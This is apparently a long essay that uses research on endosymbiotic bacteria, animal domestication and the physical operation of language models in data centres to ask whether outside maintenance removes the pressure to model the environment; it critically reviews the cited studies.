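*Buchnera* has also lost most of its sigma factors, the proteins that direct RNA polymerase (the enzyme that copies genes into RNA) to particular sets of genes. The common ancestor of *Buchnera* and *E. coli* probably had six. *Buchnera* has kept two, one for everyday use and one for responding to heat. Brinza and colleagues found only 19 regulatory proteins, seven of which work by changing how the whole chromosome coils. Three others control specific genes in *E. coli*, but *Buchnera* no longer has most of those genes. It also cannot make the molecule that *E. coli* uses as a signal when it runs short of amino acids.

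One regulator, which controls the production of the amino acid methionine, survives intact only in the *Buchnera* of the greenbug, a grain aphid. The pea aphid's *Buchnera* has a broken remnant of it, and the other three strains have lost it. The biologist Nancy Moran and colleagues suggested that the greenbug's strain kept the regulator because the supply of a related amino acid varies a great deal in that insect's diet. This is a hypothesis about one gene, but it fits the idea that bacteria keep their controls where conditions still change.

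Other parts of the control system are better preserved. Bacteria often copy several related genes as a single unit, called an operon. Brinza and colleagues examined 55 copying units in *Buchnera*, including some with only one gene, and found that 26 had split or merged since the common ancestor. But genes that *E. coli* regulates together are still neighbours in *Buchnera* more often than chance would predict.

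In *Carsonella*, the damage extends to RNA polymerase. Tamames and colleagues found that the enzyme's sigma factor had lost three of its six domains and that two more were badly degraded, including the parts that recognise where a gene starts. But Rangel-Chávez and colleagues built three-dimensional computer models of the enzyme and concluded that it could still recognise all but one of the usual start signals. Neither team tested the enzyme in a living cell.

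*Buchnera*'s lack of two-component sensors is normal for a bacterium with so small a genome, so it doesn't show on its own that living in a host made sensing useless. Galperin (2005), in *A census of membrane-bound and intracellular signal transduction proteins in bacteria*, counted seven classes of signalling proteins in 167 species of bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms). He found that their number grows roughly as the square of genome size, and that the same is true of histidine kinases alone. The pea aphid's *Buchnera* has a genome about one-seventh the size of *E. coli*'s, so it should have about one-fiftieth of *E. coli*'s 30 histidine kinases, which is less than one.

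### When the aphid gets hot or hungry

Experiments are better evidence than gene counts because they show what the bacteria do when conditions change. When researchers changed the amount of particular amino acids in aphids' food, the activity of *Buchnera*'s genes mostly changed little. But its leucine genes became more active a day after the food ran short of leucine, although the response was no longer significant after a week.

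These results are hard to interpret because the experimenters changed the aphid's food, not the bacterium's. *Buchnera* may be unable to respond, or the aphid may have compensated for the change before it reached the bacteria. *Tyrosine pathway regulation is host-mediated in the pea aphid symbiosis* reports that the aphid does regulate one amino acid, tyrosine, during late embryonic and early larval development.

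Aphids can't moderate heat in this way. Even so, heat raised the activity of only five heat-shock genes in the greenbug's *Buchnera* (Dunbar, Wilson and colleagues, 2007, *Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts*). Many other genes that bacteria normally make more active in heat are always highly active in *Buchnera*.

Dunbar and colleagues then studied *Buchnera* that had lost one of its remaining responses. The gene *ibpA* codes for a protein that bacteria use against heat damage. A run of 11 adenines (one of the four DNA letters) comes just before the gene, and in some laboratory aphids the bacteria had lost one adenine from it. Four hours at 35 °C raised the activity of the normal gene at least thirteenfold but had almost no effect on the mutant.

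The consequences for the aphids depended on temperature:

- **After heat.** Young aphids spent four hours at 35 °C. By adulthood, those with mutant bacteria had less than 0.1% as many *Buchnera* as unheated aphids, and most failed to reproduce. Aphids with normal bacteria kept about 30%.
- **In constant cool or mild conditions.** At 15 °C and 20 °C, aphids with the mutant bacteria produced offspring faster.

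This is close to a scrambling test. The mutation breaks the link between temperature and the bacterium's response, and the bacteria persist much less well in the heat. It isn't a clean test, because the mutation also lowers *ibpA* activity at every temperature. So tracking temperature helps *Buchnera* persist, even though an aphid maintains it.

The mutation also arose twice in laboratory lines kept at cool temperatures, and each time it took over completely or almost completely. In the wild, Dunbar and colleagues found it in Wisconsin and New York but not in Arizona or Utah. Where heat is rare, the heat response seems unnecessary and even disadvantageous.

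### What the host needs

While *Buchnera* was losing its sensors, it kept most of its genes for making essential amino acids. *Ecological and Temporal Constraints in the Evolution of Bacterial Genomes* reports that it even gained extra copies of some, such as those for tryptophan and leucine. This is probably because an aphid grows poorly and has few offspring if its bacteria stop supplying amino acids, and the bacteria reach the next generation only through those offspring.

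A host doesn't protect these genes if it can get what they provide elsewhere. The *Buchnera* in *Cinara cedri* has lost its genes for making tryptophan, and a second bacterium in the same aphid probably makes up for this. Because the *Carsonella* strain they studied has lost the pathways for histidine, phenylalanine and tryptophan, Tamames and colleagues suspect that its psyllid host has another, undetected partner. Alarcón and colleagues describe aphids in which yeast-like organisms have entirely replaced *Buchnera*.

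Some control of the amino-acid genes may survive too, in a form the early studies weren't designed to find. Small RNAs are short molecules that can change how much protein a cell makes from a gene. Thairu and colleagues found 36 and 32 of them in their two *Carsonella* strains, most matching genes for making essential amino acids. In the potato psyllid, two that match arginine and leucine genes differed in amount between nymphs (young insects) and adults. The insect's growth into an adult matters to the bacteria because they move to the ovaries of adult females to reach the next generation. Thairu and Hansen (2019), in *Changes in Aphid Host Plant Diet Influence the Small-RNA Expression Profiles*, likewise found that *Buchnera*'s small RNAs changed when aphids fed on different plants.

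Sceptics argue that many of these small RNAs are noise. The DNA of such bacteria consists mostly of the letters A and T, so sequences that look like the start of a gene turn up by chance, and the cell copies stretches of DNA for no purpose. Thairu and colleagues reply that 11 of the small RNAs occur in both strains, and that for eight of these the matching part of the protein has changed less than the rest. Those eight are therefore unlikely to be pure noise. But a difference in the amount of a small RNA doesn't show that the amount of protein changed, and the samples from nymphs contained far less bacterial RNA than those from adults. At most, the evidence suggests that *Carsonella* may still adjust some of what it makes for its host.

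### Relaxed selection or bad luck?

The case supports self-maintenance arguments only if the bacteria lost their sensors because they no longer needed them. Natural selection on a trait weakens when the trait stops affecting survival or reproduction, which biologists call relaxed selection. But small populations can also lose useful genes by chance.

Each offspring inherits only some of its mother's bacteria, so a slightly harmful mutation can spread by chance, which biologists call drift. *Buchnera* doesn't exchange genes, so a lineage can't replace a damaged gene with a working copy from another lineage. Each time the least damaged lineage happens to die out, the remaining lineages are all a little worse. This process is called Muller's ratchet because it moves in only one direction. If it explains the missing sensors, *Buchnera* might have been better off keeping them, so their loss is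 weak evidence that it didn't need them.

Drift doesn't easily explain which genes *Buchnera* lost, though. The bottleneck between mother and offspring affects the whole genome, yet Brinza and colleagues found that *Buchnera* has lost an unusually large share of its genes for transport, regulation and responding to stimuli, and kept an unusually large share of those for central metabolism. Relaxed selection predicts this pattern.

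Some regulators may have become useless simply because the genes they controlled were lost. *E. coli* regulates 83% of its genes for breaking compounds down but only 40% of those for building them up. *Buchnera* has kept only 9% of the pathways for breaking compounds down, so it has much less left to regulate.

Drift surely caused some of the genetic damage in these bacteria. Some of their heat-shock genes are always highly expressed, and Dunbar and colleagues mention the interpretation that the products of these genes stabilize proteins weakened by accumulated mutations. Host-bound bacteria have also lost genes for repairing DNA, which are hard to call useless. *Signs of Neutralization in a Redundant Gene Involved in Homologous Recombination* attributes genome reduction to both drift and relaxed selection, which seems right. But relaxed selection looks like the better explanation for the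 loss of sensing.

But relaxed selection may not require a host. Some free-living ocean bacteria also have small genomes. *Prochlorococcus*, which lives by photosynthesis, has a genome less than half the size of *E. coli*'s. Its populations are enormous, so Muller's ratchet is an unlikely cause of its small genome. Galperin notes that marine cyanobacteria, including *Prochlorococcus*, have few signalling proteins. The same is true of *Sulfolobus solfataricus*, an archaeon from hot acidic springs, which has nine among its 2,977 proteins. He concludes that organisms in stable environments can manage with simple signalling.

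One exception is *Wolinella succinogenes*, which lives in the steady, nutrient-rich rumen of cattle but has unusually many signalling proteins for its genome size. His census also leaves out the simplest regulators, in which a single protein both senses and responds.

The ocean bacteria therefore suggest that steady conditions remove the pressure to sense, whether a host or the environment provides them. This fits the earlier example of *E. coli*, which maintains itself in a well-stirred flask but gains almost nothing there from tracking sugar.

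Bacteria maintained by a host can still face changing conditions. *Wolbachia*, another bacterium that lives inside insect cells, moves between its host's tissues and occasionally between hosts. Suliman, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cappable-Seq reveals the transcriptional landscape of stress responses*, exposed it to cold, heat and antibiotics in mosquito cells and found complex changes in its gene activity.

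Maintenance by a host therefore seems to remove the pressure to model the particular things the host keeps steady. *Buchnera* still needs to respond to heat, because the aphid doesn't control its own temperature, and to make amino acids, because the aphid's offspring depend on them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

*Buchnera* is weak evidence, though it may be true, that a language model would keep whatever abilities its users pay for and have no need to track the power supply that its operators maintain.

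Unlike a stored language model, *Buchnera* still does part of its own maintenance. The aphid supplies sugar, but the bacterium breaks it down for energy and builds its own proteins.

The bacteria also lose abilities because they copy their DNA with errors, and natural selection stops removing the errors in genes that no longer matter. Copies of a language model's weight file are normally exact. If a model can answer detailed questions about medieval coins, the thousandth copy could answer them as well as the first, even if nobody had ever asked one. The model may lose some of this ability if developers retrain it on other things, but the loss would then come from the retraining rather than from disuse.

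Most importantly, *Buchnera* cannot regain a lost sense, because it can't take in genes from other bacteria and nobody rebuilds it. Developers can retrain a model and give it abilities it never had, while its operators still supply all its power and repairs. The loss of senses in an insect's bacteria under outside maintenance is therefore no reason to expect AI systems to lose their world models or fail to acquire them.

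## Domesticated animals and selection by keepers

A farmer feeds and shelters pigs, much as an aphid feeds and houses its bacteria, but the farmer also decides which pigs breed. Keepers' care weakens natural selection for the ability to find food and avoid predators, and their choice of breeding animals selects for whatever abilities they want.

A domesticated animal still does much of its own maintenance. A pig doesn't have to find its feed, but it digests the feed and heals its own wounds.

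Most research on how domestication affects animals' minds has measured their brains. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so if keepers' care makes some abilities unnecessary, animals with smaller brains should do better. Biologists have long explained the small brains of domesticated animals this way.

### The brains of pigs and dogs

Older studies found that pigs' brains were 30 to 40% smaller than those of wild boar, the largest reduction in any domesticated species. In *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024) used scans of 92 adult skulls to measure the space inside the braincase. It was about 18% smaller in pigs from mainland Europe and Britain than in wild boar hunted in France. The difference was 13% when they included small Corsican pigs and boar raised in captivity.

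Even the 18% is uncertain. Cucchi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference when they compared the hunted boar with each domestic group separately. They did find an effect of breeding history in a joint test, but it explained only about 13% of the variation in brain volume.

The study also included six Berkshires, a traditional British breed selected for meat. Cucchi and colleagues expected them to have especially small brains, because an animal that puts more energy into muscle has less left for its brain. Their brains were 12% larger than those of landraces (traditional local breeds), although this difference wasn't significant either. This result may mean that pigs' brains shrank early in domestication rather than under recent breeding for meat, but only skulls from archaeological sites could settle that.

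The study's 18 feral pigs came from northern Australia, where settlers' pigs escaped or were set free in the nineteenth century. Their brains were 14% smaller than those of wild boar and no larger than those of domestic pigs, although one might expect brains to grow again in the wild if keepers' care had shrunk them. Cucchi and colleagues suggest that hunger and drought favoured smaller brains. A return to self-maintenance may therefore make finding food more important while making a large brain harder to sustain. The comparison is imperfect because some of these pigs' ancestors came from Asia and the wild boar were French. Other researchers have found relatively large brains in feral pigs in Sardinia and in feral mink.

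Captivity alone didn't shrink the brain. Cucchi and colleagues also studied 22 wild boar caught at six months and raised in a stall or an enclosure. As adults, their brains were about 6% larger than those of hunted boar, though again not significantly. A steady, protein-rich diet or regular contact with carers may explain the difference.

Lazzarini, Ronci and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative cytoarchitectural and proteomic analysis of the primary motor cortex*, found a larger gap when they weighed the brains of six pigs and six wild boar. The pigs' brains averaged 110 grams, 26% less than the boars' 149, although the pigs' bodies were more than twice as heavy. Age may account for some of the difference. Lazzarini and colleagues report only that the pigs were over 10 months old and the boar over 12 months, and the brains of Cucchi's captive boar grew by a third between 6 and 25 months.

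Dogs' brains are at least 24% smaller than wolves', relative to body size. Garamszegi and Kolm (2024), in *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog*, asked whether this is unusual among canids, the family that includes wolves, foxes and jackals. Using data on 25 species, they estimated how brain size varies with body size across the family tree, leaving the dog out. They then predicted the dog's brain size from its body weight and checked whether its actual brain size fell outside the range containing 95% of the predictions.

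Modern breeds vary widely, so Garamszegi and Kolm ran the test separately for 11 ancient ones. Eight fell within the predicted range, including the basenji and the greyhound. The akita, the Alaskan malamute and the chow chow fell outside it. The clearest outlier in the family was the common raccoon dog, a wild species whose brain was smaller than over 99.6% of the predictions. It is the only canid that hibernates, and Garamszegi and Kolm think that months without food may prevent large brains from evolving.

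Brains as small as most dogs' would not be surprising in an undomesticated canid, so a dog's small brain is weak evidence that keepers' care made some ability unnecessary. Domestication may still have changed the dog's brain.

### Junglefowl bred for tameness

Unlike comparisons between breeds and their wild relatives, a breeding experiment can separate the effects of keepers' choices from those of their care, because all the animals receive the same care. Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden have run one with red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens. In each generation, a person slowly approached every 12-week-old bird for three minutes and then tried to touch it. The researchers bred the calmest birds together to make a tame line and the most frightened together to make a fearful one.

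Agnvall, Bélteky and Jensen (2017), in *Brain size is reduced by selection for tameness in Red Junglefowl*, weighed the birds' brains after five generations of selection. Fearful birds had heavier brains than tame ones, in grams and as a share of body weight. The paper's title is misleading, though, because the tame birds' brains did not differ significantly in weight from those of the original population, so most of the gap came from an increase in the fearful line's brain weight.

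In *Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition*, Katajamaa and Jensen (2020) examined 36 five-week-old chicks from the tenth generation and found that the tame ones now had the heavier brains. They also had much heavier bodies, so their brains made up a smaller share of their weight. When Katajamaa and Jensen adjusted statistically for body weight, the difference in brain weight between the lines disappeared.

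A brain can be smaller for its body size only because the body has grown, which is a serious problem when keepers breed animals for meat or eggs. *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* (Guerrero-Bosagna, Pértille and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. White Leghorns, a breed of laying hen, have smaller brains for their size than junglefowl. But when researchers crossed the two, they found that the gene variants for larger brains came from the Leghorns, whose large bodies had hidden the effect. Body size can also mislead in the other direction. *Long-term impacts of captivity on skull morphology and endocranial volume* reports that captive dunnarts, which are small marsupials, have larger braincases than wild ones, probably because they grow larger overall.

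Selecting for tameness may also have side effects. Guerrero-Bosagna and colleagues crossed the tame and fearful junglefowl and found that some stretches of DNA that influence fear of humans also influence the relative sizes of brain regions. Either the same genes affect both traits, or separate genes lie close together and birds tend to inherit them as a group. Keepers who selected only for calmness could therefore have changed the birds' brains by accident, even if the birds still needed all their old abilities.

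Katajamaa and Jensen also tested memory. They put eight-day-old chicks in a small box and flashed a blue light, which is harmless but startles them. Some of the chicks had seen five flashes the day before. According to the paper, tame chicks with this experience reacted less on the second day, while fearful chicks reacted about as strongly as if they had never seen the light. If so, breeding for tameness improved the birds' ability to learn that something alarming is safe, which helps an animal living among people and machines.

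The paper's statistics make this hard to assess. It reports a significant difference between the lines among experienced chicks, but the test result it gives for this is not significant. It also gives a significant result for the inexperienced chicks, so the two results may have been swapped.

In another test, chicks could learn that one of two patterned compartments contained mealworms, and the lines performed alike. This result is weak evidence about learning in general, because the chicks had only five half-minute visits to each compartment, and other researchers recommend 25 to 30 minutes of training.

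The experiment also has only one tame line and one fearful line, so some of the differences between them may be due to drift rather than selection.

### What brain size can't show

Total brain size doesn't show how the parts of the brain have changed. The cerebellum, which helps to control movement among other things, takes up 15 to 20% more of the brain in domestic chickens than in junglefowl. Agnvall and colleagues found that it also took up more of the brain in their tame birds than in their fearful ones, while the telencephalon, which is involved in learning, took up less. Cell density within a part can differ too. Lazzarini and colleagues found that one type of inhibitory nerve cell was less densely packed in the motor cortex of pigs than in that of wild boars.

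More importantly, none of these measurements shows how well an animal models its surroundings. A brain's weight doesn't indicate what information it contains. Katajamaa and Jensen say they have no evidence linking their birds' behaviour to the differences in their brains. To find out whether pigs have lost the ability to keep track of food, for example, researchers would have to hide food from pigs and wild boar raised in similar conditions and see which remembered where it was.

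### Dogs, wolves and human pointing

Research on dogs has come closer to this kind of test. A researcher hides food in one of two bowls and points to that bowl, and the animal chooses one. Guessing would succeed half the time, so an animal that does better is using the researcher's behaviour to predict where the food is.

In 2002, Hare and colleagues reported that dogs did better than wolves at using human cues, such as pointing, to find hidden food, and proposed that dogs had acquired the skill during domestication. In 2008, Udell and colleagues objected that the study had tested wolves and dogs under different conditions. When they tested both under the same conditions, the wolves did at least as well.

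Upbringing matters too, and hand-raised wolves are the best available test of its effect. Gácsi, Gyoöri and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, tested how well hand-raised wolves and dogs followed human pointing. At eight weeks, wolves and dogs did equally well when the researcher pointed at a bowl from close by. At four months, only the dogs did better than chance. Adult wolves did as well as adult dogs. The wolves also took longer to make eye contact and struggled more with the person holding them.

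Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2021) began the largest recent dispute with *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Dogs*. They gave a set of tests to 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies. People had looked after the wolves for 12 or 24 hours a day from about ten days old, while the dogs stayed with their mothers for six weeks and saw people mainly during routine care. The dogs were still better at reading human gestures.

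Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Wynne (2022) reanalysed the pointing results in *Rearing condition and willingness to approach a stranger explain differences*. More than half the dogs had moved into family homes before the test, and only those dogs did significantly better than the wolves. The dogs were also about 30 times as willing to approach a stranger, and a stranger ran the tests. A statistical model using only this willingness explained the results as well as one using only species.

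*Response to Hansen Wheat et al* (Salomons, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the puppies that still lived with their litters. In the "marker" test, the researcher marked the right bowl with an object instead of pointing.

| Puppies | Number | Correct with pointing | Correct with marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs still with their litter, average age 7.6 weeks | 13 | 70.5% | 85.9% |
| Wolves, average age 8.4 weeks | 5 | 60% | 56.7% |
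| Wolves, 12 weeks old | 13 | 57.7% | 56.4% |

The result for pointing is weak. The young dogs' lead over the 12-week-old wolves was just significant (p = 0.048), but only in a one-tailed test, which assumes that any difference will favour the dogs. A two-tailed test would give about 0.10. The result for the marker is much stronger, and family life can't explain it, since these dogs had not yet moved in with families.

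Shyness is harder to rule out. Salomons and colleagues note that a puppy has to approach the stranger whether it chooses the right bowl or the wrong one, and that the wolves did as well as the dogs in a memory test with the same set-up. These are good reasons to doubt that the wolves failed because they wouldn't come near, but a nervous wolf might come near and still miss the gesture. Salomons and colleagues accept that their data can't separate the effect of species from that of willingness to approach.

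Range and Virányi (2015), in *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation*, similarly suggest that dogs may have become more willing to accept humans as partners without becoming more attentive or cooperative in general. If so, domestication may have removed the fear that keeps young wolves from watching people closely enough to learn, rather than given dogs a new way to interpret gestures. Either way, young dogs would get more information from people than young wolves do.

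Animals don't have to be domesticated to follow human pointing, however. Hansen Wheat and colleagues list African elephants and fruit bats among the animals that can do it if they get used to people early. Experience also matters for dogs, since those in shelters tend to do worse, according to *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs' understanding of human referential communication*. But dogs don't need to live as Western pets to follow pointing. *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions* found that dogs did better than chance in Germany, Madagascar and Mongolia. The results were not significant in Vanuatu or in Peru, where only eight dogs completed the test.

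### What keepers reward

Living with people does not seem to be enough on its own to make a species good at following human pointing. Cats have also lived with people for thousands of years, but Salamon, Uccheddu and colleagues found that they followed pointing less well than dogs and often made no choice (*Dogs outperform cats both in their testability and relying on human pointing*, 2023). One explanation is that people bred dogs to work with them and had less reason to breed cats for this. Garamszegi and Kolm similarly suggest that dogs may have needed to keep more of their mental abilities than animals kept for meat, fur or labour.

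Nobody recorded the early domestication of dogs, so we don't know how much of this was deliberate. Dogs that understood people may simply have got more scraps. But breeders could select for the skill today. Salomons and colleagues cite a study of 375 puppies by Bray and colleagues in which 70% followed a point on their first try. Bray's team describes dogs' sensitivity to people as highly heritable.

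When keepers decide which animals breed, an ability can grow or shrink depending on whether it makes an animal suit its keepers. Developers who choose between AI models could have a similar effect on the models' abilities. Young dogs follow human gestures better than young wolves do. The need to find food doesn't explain this difference, because wolves' ancestors had to find all their own food, while dogs' ancestors got some of theirs from people.

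## A language model in a data centre: energy use and the digital abstraction

Unlike a pig, a language model does none of its own maintenance. Its accuracy might still affect its survival physically, for example if predicting badly made its chips run hotter or wear out sooner.

### What happens to one query

Suppose a user asks which river runs through Bordeaux. The server splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. The operator's software has already copied the model's weights from a disk into memory chips beside the processors. The processors combine the numbers with the weights, layer after layer, and produce a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

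Each bit in the memory chips is a charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chips read and rewrite every bit many times a second. This looks a little like a cell replacing its proteins, but the electricity comes from the operator, and the chips rewrite a useless weight in the same way as a useful one.

The arithmetic takes place in logic gates, small groups of transistors that connect an output wire to either a high or a low voltage. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which fans or circulating liquid carry away. If the cooling fails, the processors slow down or switch themselves off. Answering a question does not change the model's weights.

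### Why small physical differences don't matter

The voltage on a wire in a computer is never exactly right. Suppose "low" is 0 volts and "high" is 0.8, and a gate treats anything below 0.3 as low and anything above 0.5 as high. If electrical noise raises a low input to 0.1 volts, the gate's output is almost exactly what it would have been for 0 volts, so very little of the error reaches the next gate. Engineers call this restoration. Without it, small errors would build up, and a signal that lost 1% of its strength at each of a hundred stages would have 37% left.

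Sometimes a disturbance is large enough to flip a bit, and for this memory chips use error-correcting codes. A simple code adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether the number of ones in a group is odd or even:

| Check | Data bits in its group |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 4 |
| B | 1, 3 and 4 |
| C | 2, 3 and 4 |

If bit 3 flips, checks B and C fail while A still holds. Only bit 3 belongs to B and C but not to A, so the circuit can identify it and flip it back. If just one check fails, the error is in that check's own bit. Server memory commonly uses the same idea on a larger scale, with eight check bits for every 64 bits of data.

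Together, such measures create the digital abstraction, in which a computer's behaviour depends only on which symbols it stores, not on the physical details of how it stores them. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for 15 healthy nodes (servers with several machine-learning processors each). With the order of operations fixed, all 15 gave identical results for the same computation, although no two chips are physically identical.

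The digital abstraction keeps physical details out of the computation. The question about survival is whether influence also runs the other way, so that what the symbols mean affects whether the hardware preserves them. Restoration and error correction also bear on this question, because they work the same way for every pattern of bits. For example, the three checks above detect a flipped bit whether it belonged to a weight that helps the model name rivers or to one that does nothing.

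### Screening off

A factor screens off another when, once the first is known, the second makes no further difference to the outcome. For a model's file, the claim is that upkeep screens off content:

P(the file persists | content, upkeep) = P(the file persists | upkeep).

"Upkeep" means the power, cooling, repair and copying that the operator supplies. The definition should not require the hardware to be still working at the end of the period. If some weights could burn out the processor running them, looking only at cases where the processor survived would hide that effect.

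The equation also doesn't imply that content never affects persistence, because operators look at a model's answers when they decide what to maintain. If upkeep screens off content, the overall probability is

P(persists | content) = Σ P(persists | upkeep) × P(upkeep | content),

where the sum runs over the different levels of upkeep. Suppose a file has a 99.99% chance of lasting ten years with upkeep and a 70% chance without it. If operators maintain 95% of accurate models and 20% of inaccurate ones, the chances of lasting are 98.5% for an accurate model and 76% for an inaccurate one. (These figures are invented.) Accuracy makes a large difference here, but all of it comes from the operators' choices. Among the files they maintain, accurate and inaccurate models last equally well.

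One can apply the scrambling test by randomly shuffling a trained model's weights. The shuffled model produces nonsense, but its file is the same size as the original, and a disk can store it and error correction can protect it just as well. If the operator treats both files alike, they should last equally long. Shuffling is a crude test because it destroys the model's ability to compute anything useful as well as its match with the world. A purer version would change only the match, for example by renaming every river in France while leaving the model alone, and the file would survive that too.

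### The physical cost of useless information

The dissipation result in the section on bacteria implies that memory wastes energy when it doesn't help prediction. This seems to offer a way round screening off, though the amount of energy wasted this way is tiny for a language model.

Landauer's limit is the least heat that a system must release when it erases one bit, kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is

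1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The dissipation formula sets the same minimum for each bit of memory that stops being useful. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even if none of them helped to predict anything, the minimum for all of them would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of up to about 398 watts, or joules per second, for one Nvidia A100, a processor widely used for AI. At that power, the processor uses 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules in about a tenth of a billionth of a second. A model of this size also needs many such processors, because its weights fill two trillion bytes.

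The formula gives a minimum waste for each step in time. While the weights stay fixed, these minimums can't add up to more than 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules, even over billions of steps. The formula counts the information a memory loses about a signal as the signal changes, and a fixed memory can't lose more than it started with. The working data on a chip do change constantly, but even a billion bits becoming useless a billion times a second would add only about three thousandths of a watt.

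The result gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate here, because a computer breaks its assumptions. A chip under power does not start in equilibrium, and a model's answers influence what its users type next. The formula also gives a minimum, and a real chip wastes far more energy for other reasons. Bhalachandra and colleagues estimate that an arithmetic operation on the A100 uses up to about 8 × 10⁻¹² joules in the circuits that handle the data, nearly three billion times Landauer's limit. The energy lost to useless information is too small to detect in a data centre's electricity use.

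### Power does depend on the data

Even so, what a processor computes affects how much power it draws. Bhalachandra and colleagues had the A100 repeatedly multiply two square matrices with 16,384 rows each. It drew about 239 watts when every element of each matrix had the same value and about 398 watts, or 67% more, when the elements were random. The difference was smaller on an ordinary server processor, which drew about 158 watts with identical elements and 188 watts with random ones.

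Chips use some power all the time and more whenever their transistors switch. Few transistors switch if the next number to arrive has the same bits as the last one, so power use depends on how the numbers are arranged as well as on their values. Processing matrices that were half random numbers and half zeros could use as much power as processing fully random ones if the random numbers were spread evenly enough.

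The data can affect speed too. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a technical report on software for training language models, describes how engineers compared two ways of moving data between processors. One seemed faster, but the two programs were using different weights, and one program's weights were whatever numbers happened to be in memory. The advantage disappeared when the weights matched. The engineers then timed the same multiplications on an Nvidia B300 with different kinds of weights. "Grouped" means that eight smaller multiplications ran together.

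| Weights | Grouped multiplication | Single large multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from a bell curve | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Random signs, same magnitude | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
| All the same value | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zeros | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

Each figure is the median of only five timings from a single run. One plausible explanation is that a processor near its power limit slows its clock when the data make it draw more power, but the engineers didn't record power or clock speed during this run. The report also mentions experiments by Gregersen and colleagues in which different data changed an A100's power use by almost 40% while the running time stayed the same.

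So the content of a model's weights can affect the power and time it needs, but this doesn't push models towards accuracy. Of the weights in the table, those that are all zeros use the least power, so choosing weights only to save electricity would favour a network that contains no information.

Neither study compared a trained model with a shuffled copy of itself. Trained weights vary irregularly from one to the next, so shuffling them would probably have little effect on the energy used per token. The operator would pay for any difference. Extra heat may also wear out a processor sooner, but the operator can replace it and load the same file.

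### When the hardware makes mistakes

The digital abstraction sometimes fails. In silent data corruption, a faulty processor gives a wrong result without any error signal. Error correction in memory doesn't help if the number was already wrong when it was stored.

Long training runs use so many processors that silent corruption happens regularly. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's report that it caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 processors. Google estimated that it happened every week or two during Gemini's training.

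To study the effects, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 faulty nodes that a cloud company had removed from service. They trained the same model on a faulty node and a healthy one at the same time and compared the results. On the worst node, nearly 3% of the values that one part of the network produced were wrong, while several nodes showed no errors in that test.

Most of the errors did little harm. In pre-training, the weights on faulty nodes drifted away from those on healthy ones, but the models predicted about equally well. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model to answer multiple-choice questions. Most of the models fine-tuned on faulty nodes scored about as well as the one fine-tuned on a healthy node, and they disagreed with its answers no more often than a model that had seen the training examples in a different order did.

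One exception was the model fine-tuned on node 6 with a set of questions called CosmosQA. Its error suddenly jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model scored 0%, against 90.8% for the healthy node's model. Physical damage ruined this model's accuracy, but the loss of accuracy didn't damage its file, which a disk could store just as well as the other model's.

People and their software find and repair the faults. The cloud company tests a node when it is installed and again whenever a customer returns it. One test is a small training run whose correct results the company already knows. It repairs nodes that fail and returns them to service. Researchers have also proposed protection during training:

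- Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious changes to the weights and repeat the latest training step when they find one.
- Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that errors in one part of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, have especially lasting effects. Their method recomputes that part and makes other checks, which adds between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time.

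A model's performance can trigger such repairs, much like the server that sounds an alarm when a disk is failing. If the model's predictions suddenly get worse during training, engineers may investigate and find the faulty processor. This signal is unreliable, because one of the faulty nodes in Ma and colleagues' experiments kept disturbing the calculations without visibly affecting the model's training error. It also works only because engineers want an accurate model and are watching for signs of trouble.

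### Electricity bills

Energy costs can also lead operators to stop running a model. An A100 processor drawing 398 watts all year uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $350 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, and a popular model runs on thousands of processors. Operators can save money by storing each weight in fewer bits, by training a smaller model to imitate the large one, or by withdrawing the model.

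The electricity bill depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes. A shuffled model of the same size would cost about as much per token as the original, but nobody would pay to run it. Accuracy therefore affects whether the people with the budget consider a model worth its electricity. It may also increase the total bill, since an accurate model attracts more users. A bacterium that wastes energy has less left for its own repair, but when a successful language model uses a great deal of energy, its operators may respond by adding processors.

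### Machines that gain energy by predicting

None of this means that prediction and energy are always separate in machines. Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues (2024), in *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization*, analyse a theoretical engine that reads a tape of symbols and uses patterns in them to turn heat from its surroundings into work. Suppose each symbol is one of N possibilities and the engine gave probability *p* to the one that actually came next. With an ideally efficient engine, the work it gains from that symbol is

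W = kT (ln *p* + ln N).

With two possible symbols, an engine gains about 0.59 kT of energy if it gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.9, and loses about 1.61 kT if it gave that symbol a probability of 0.1. An engine that always gives each symbol a probability of one half neither gains nor loses energy. An engine can also fit one stretch of tape so closely that it wastes energy on the next, which Boyd and colleagues call thermodynamic overfitting.

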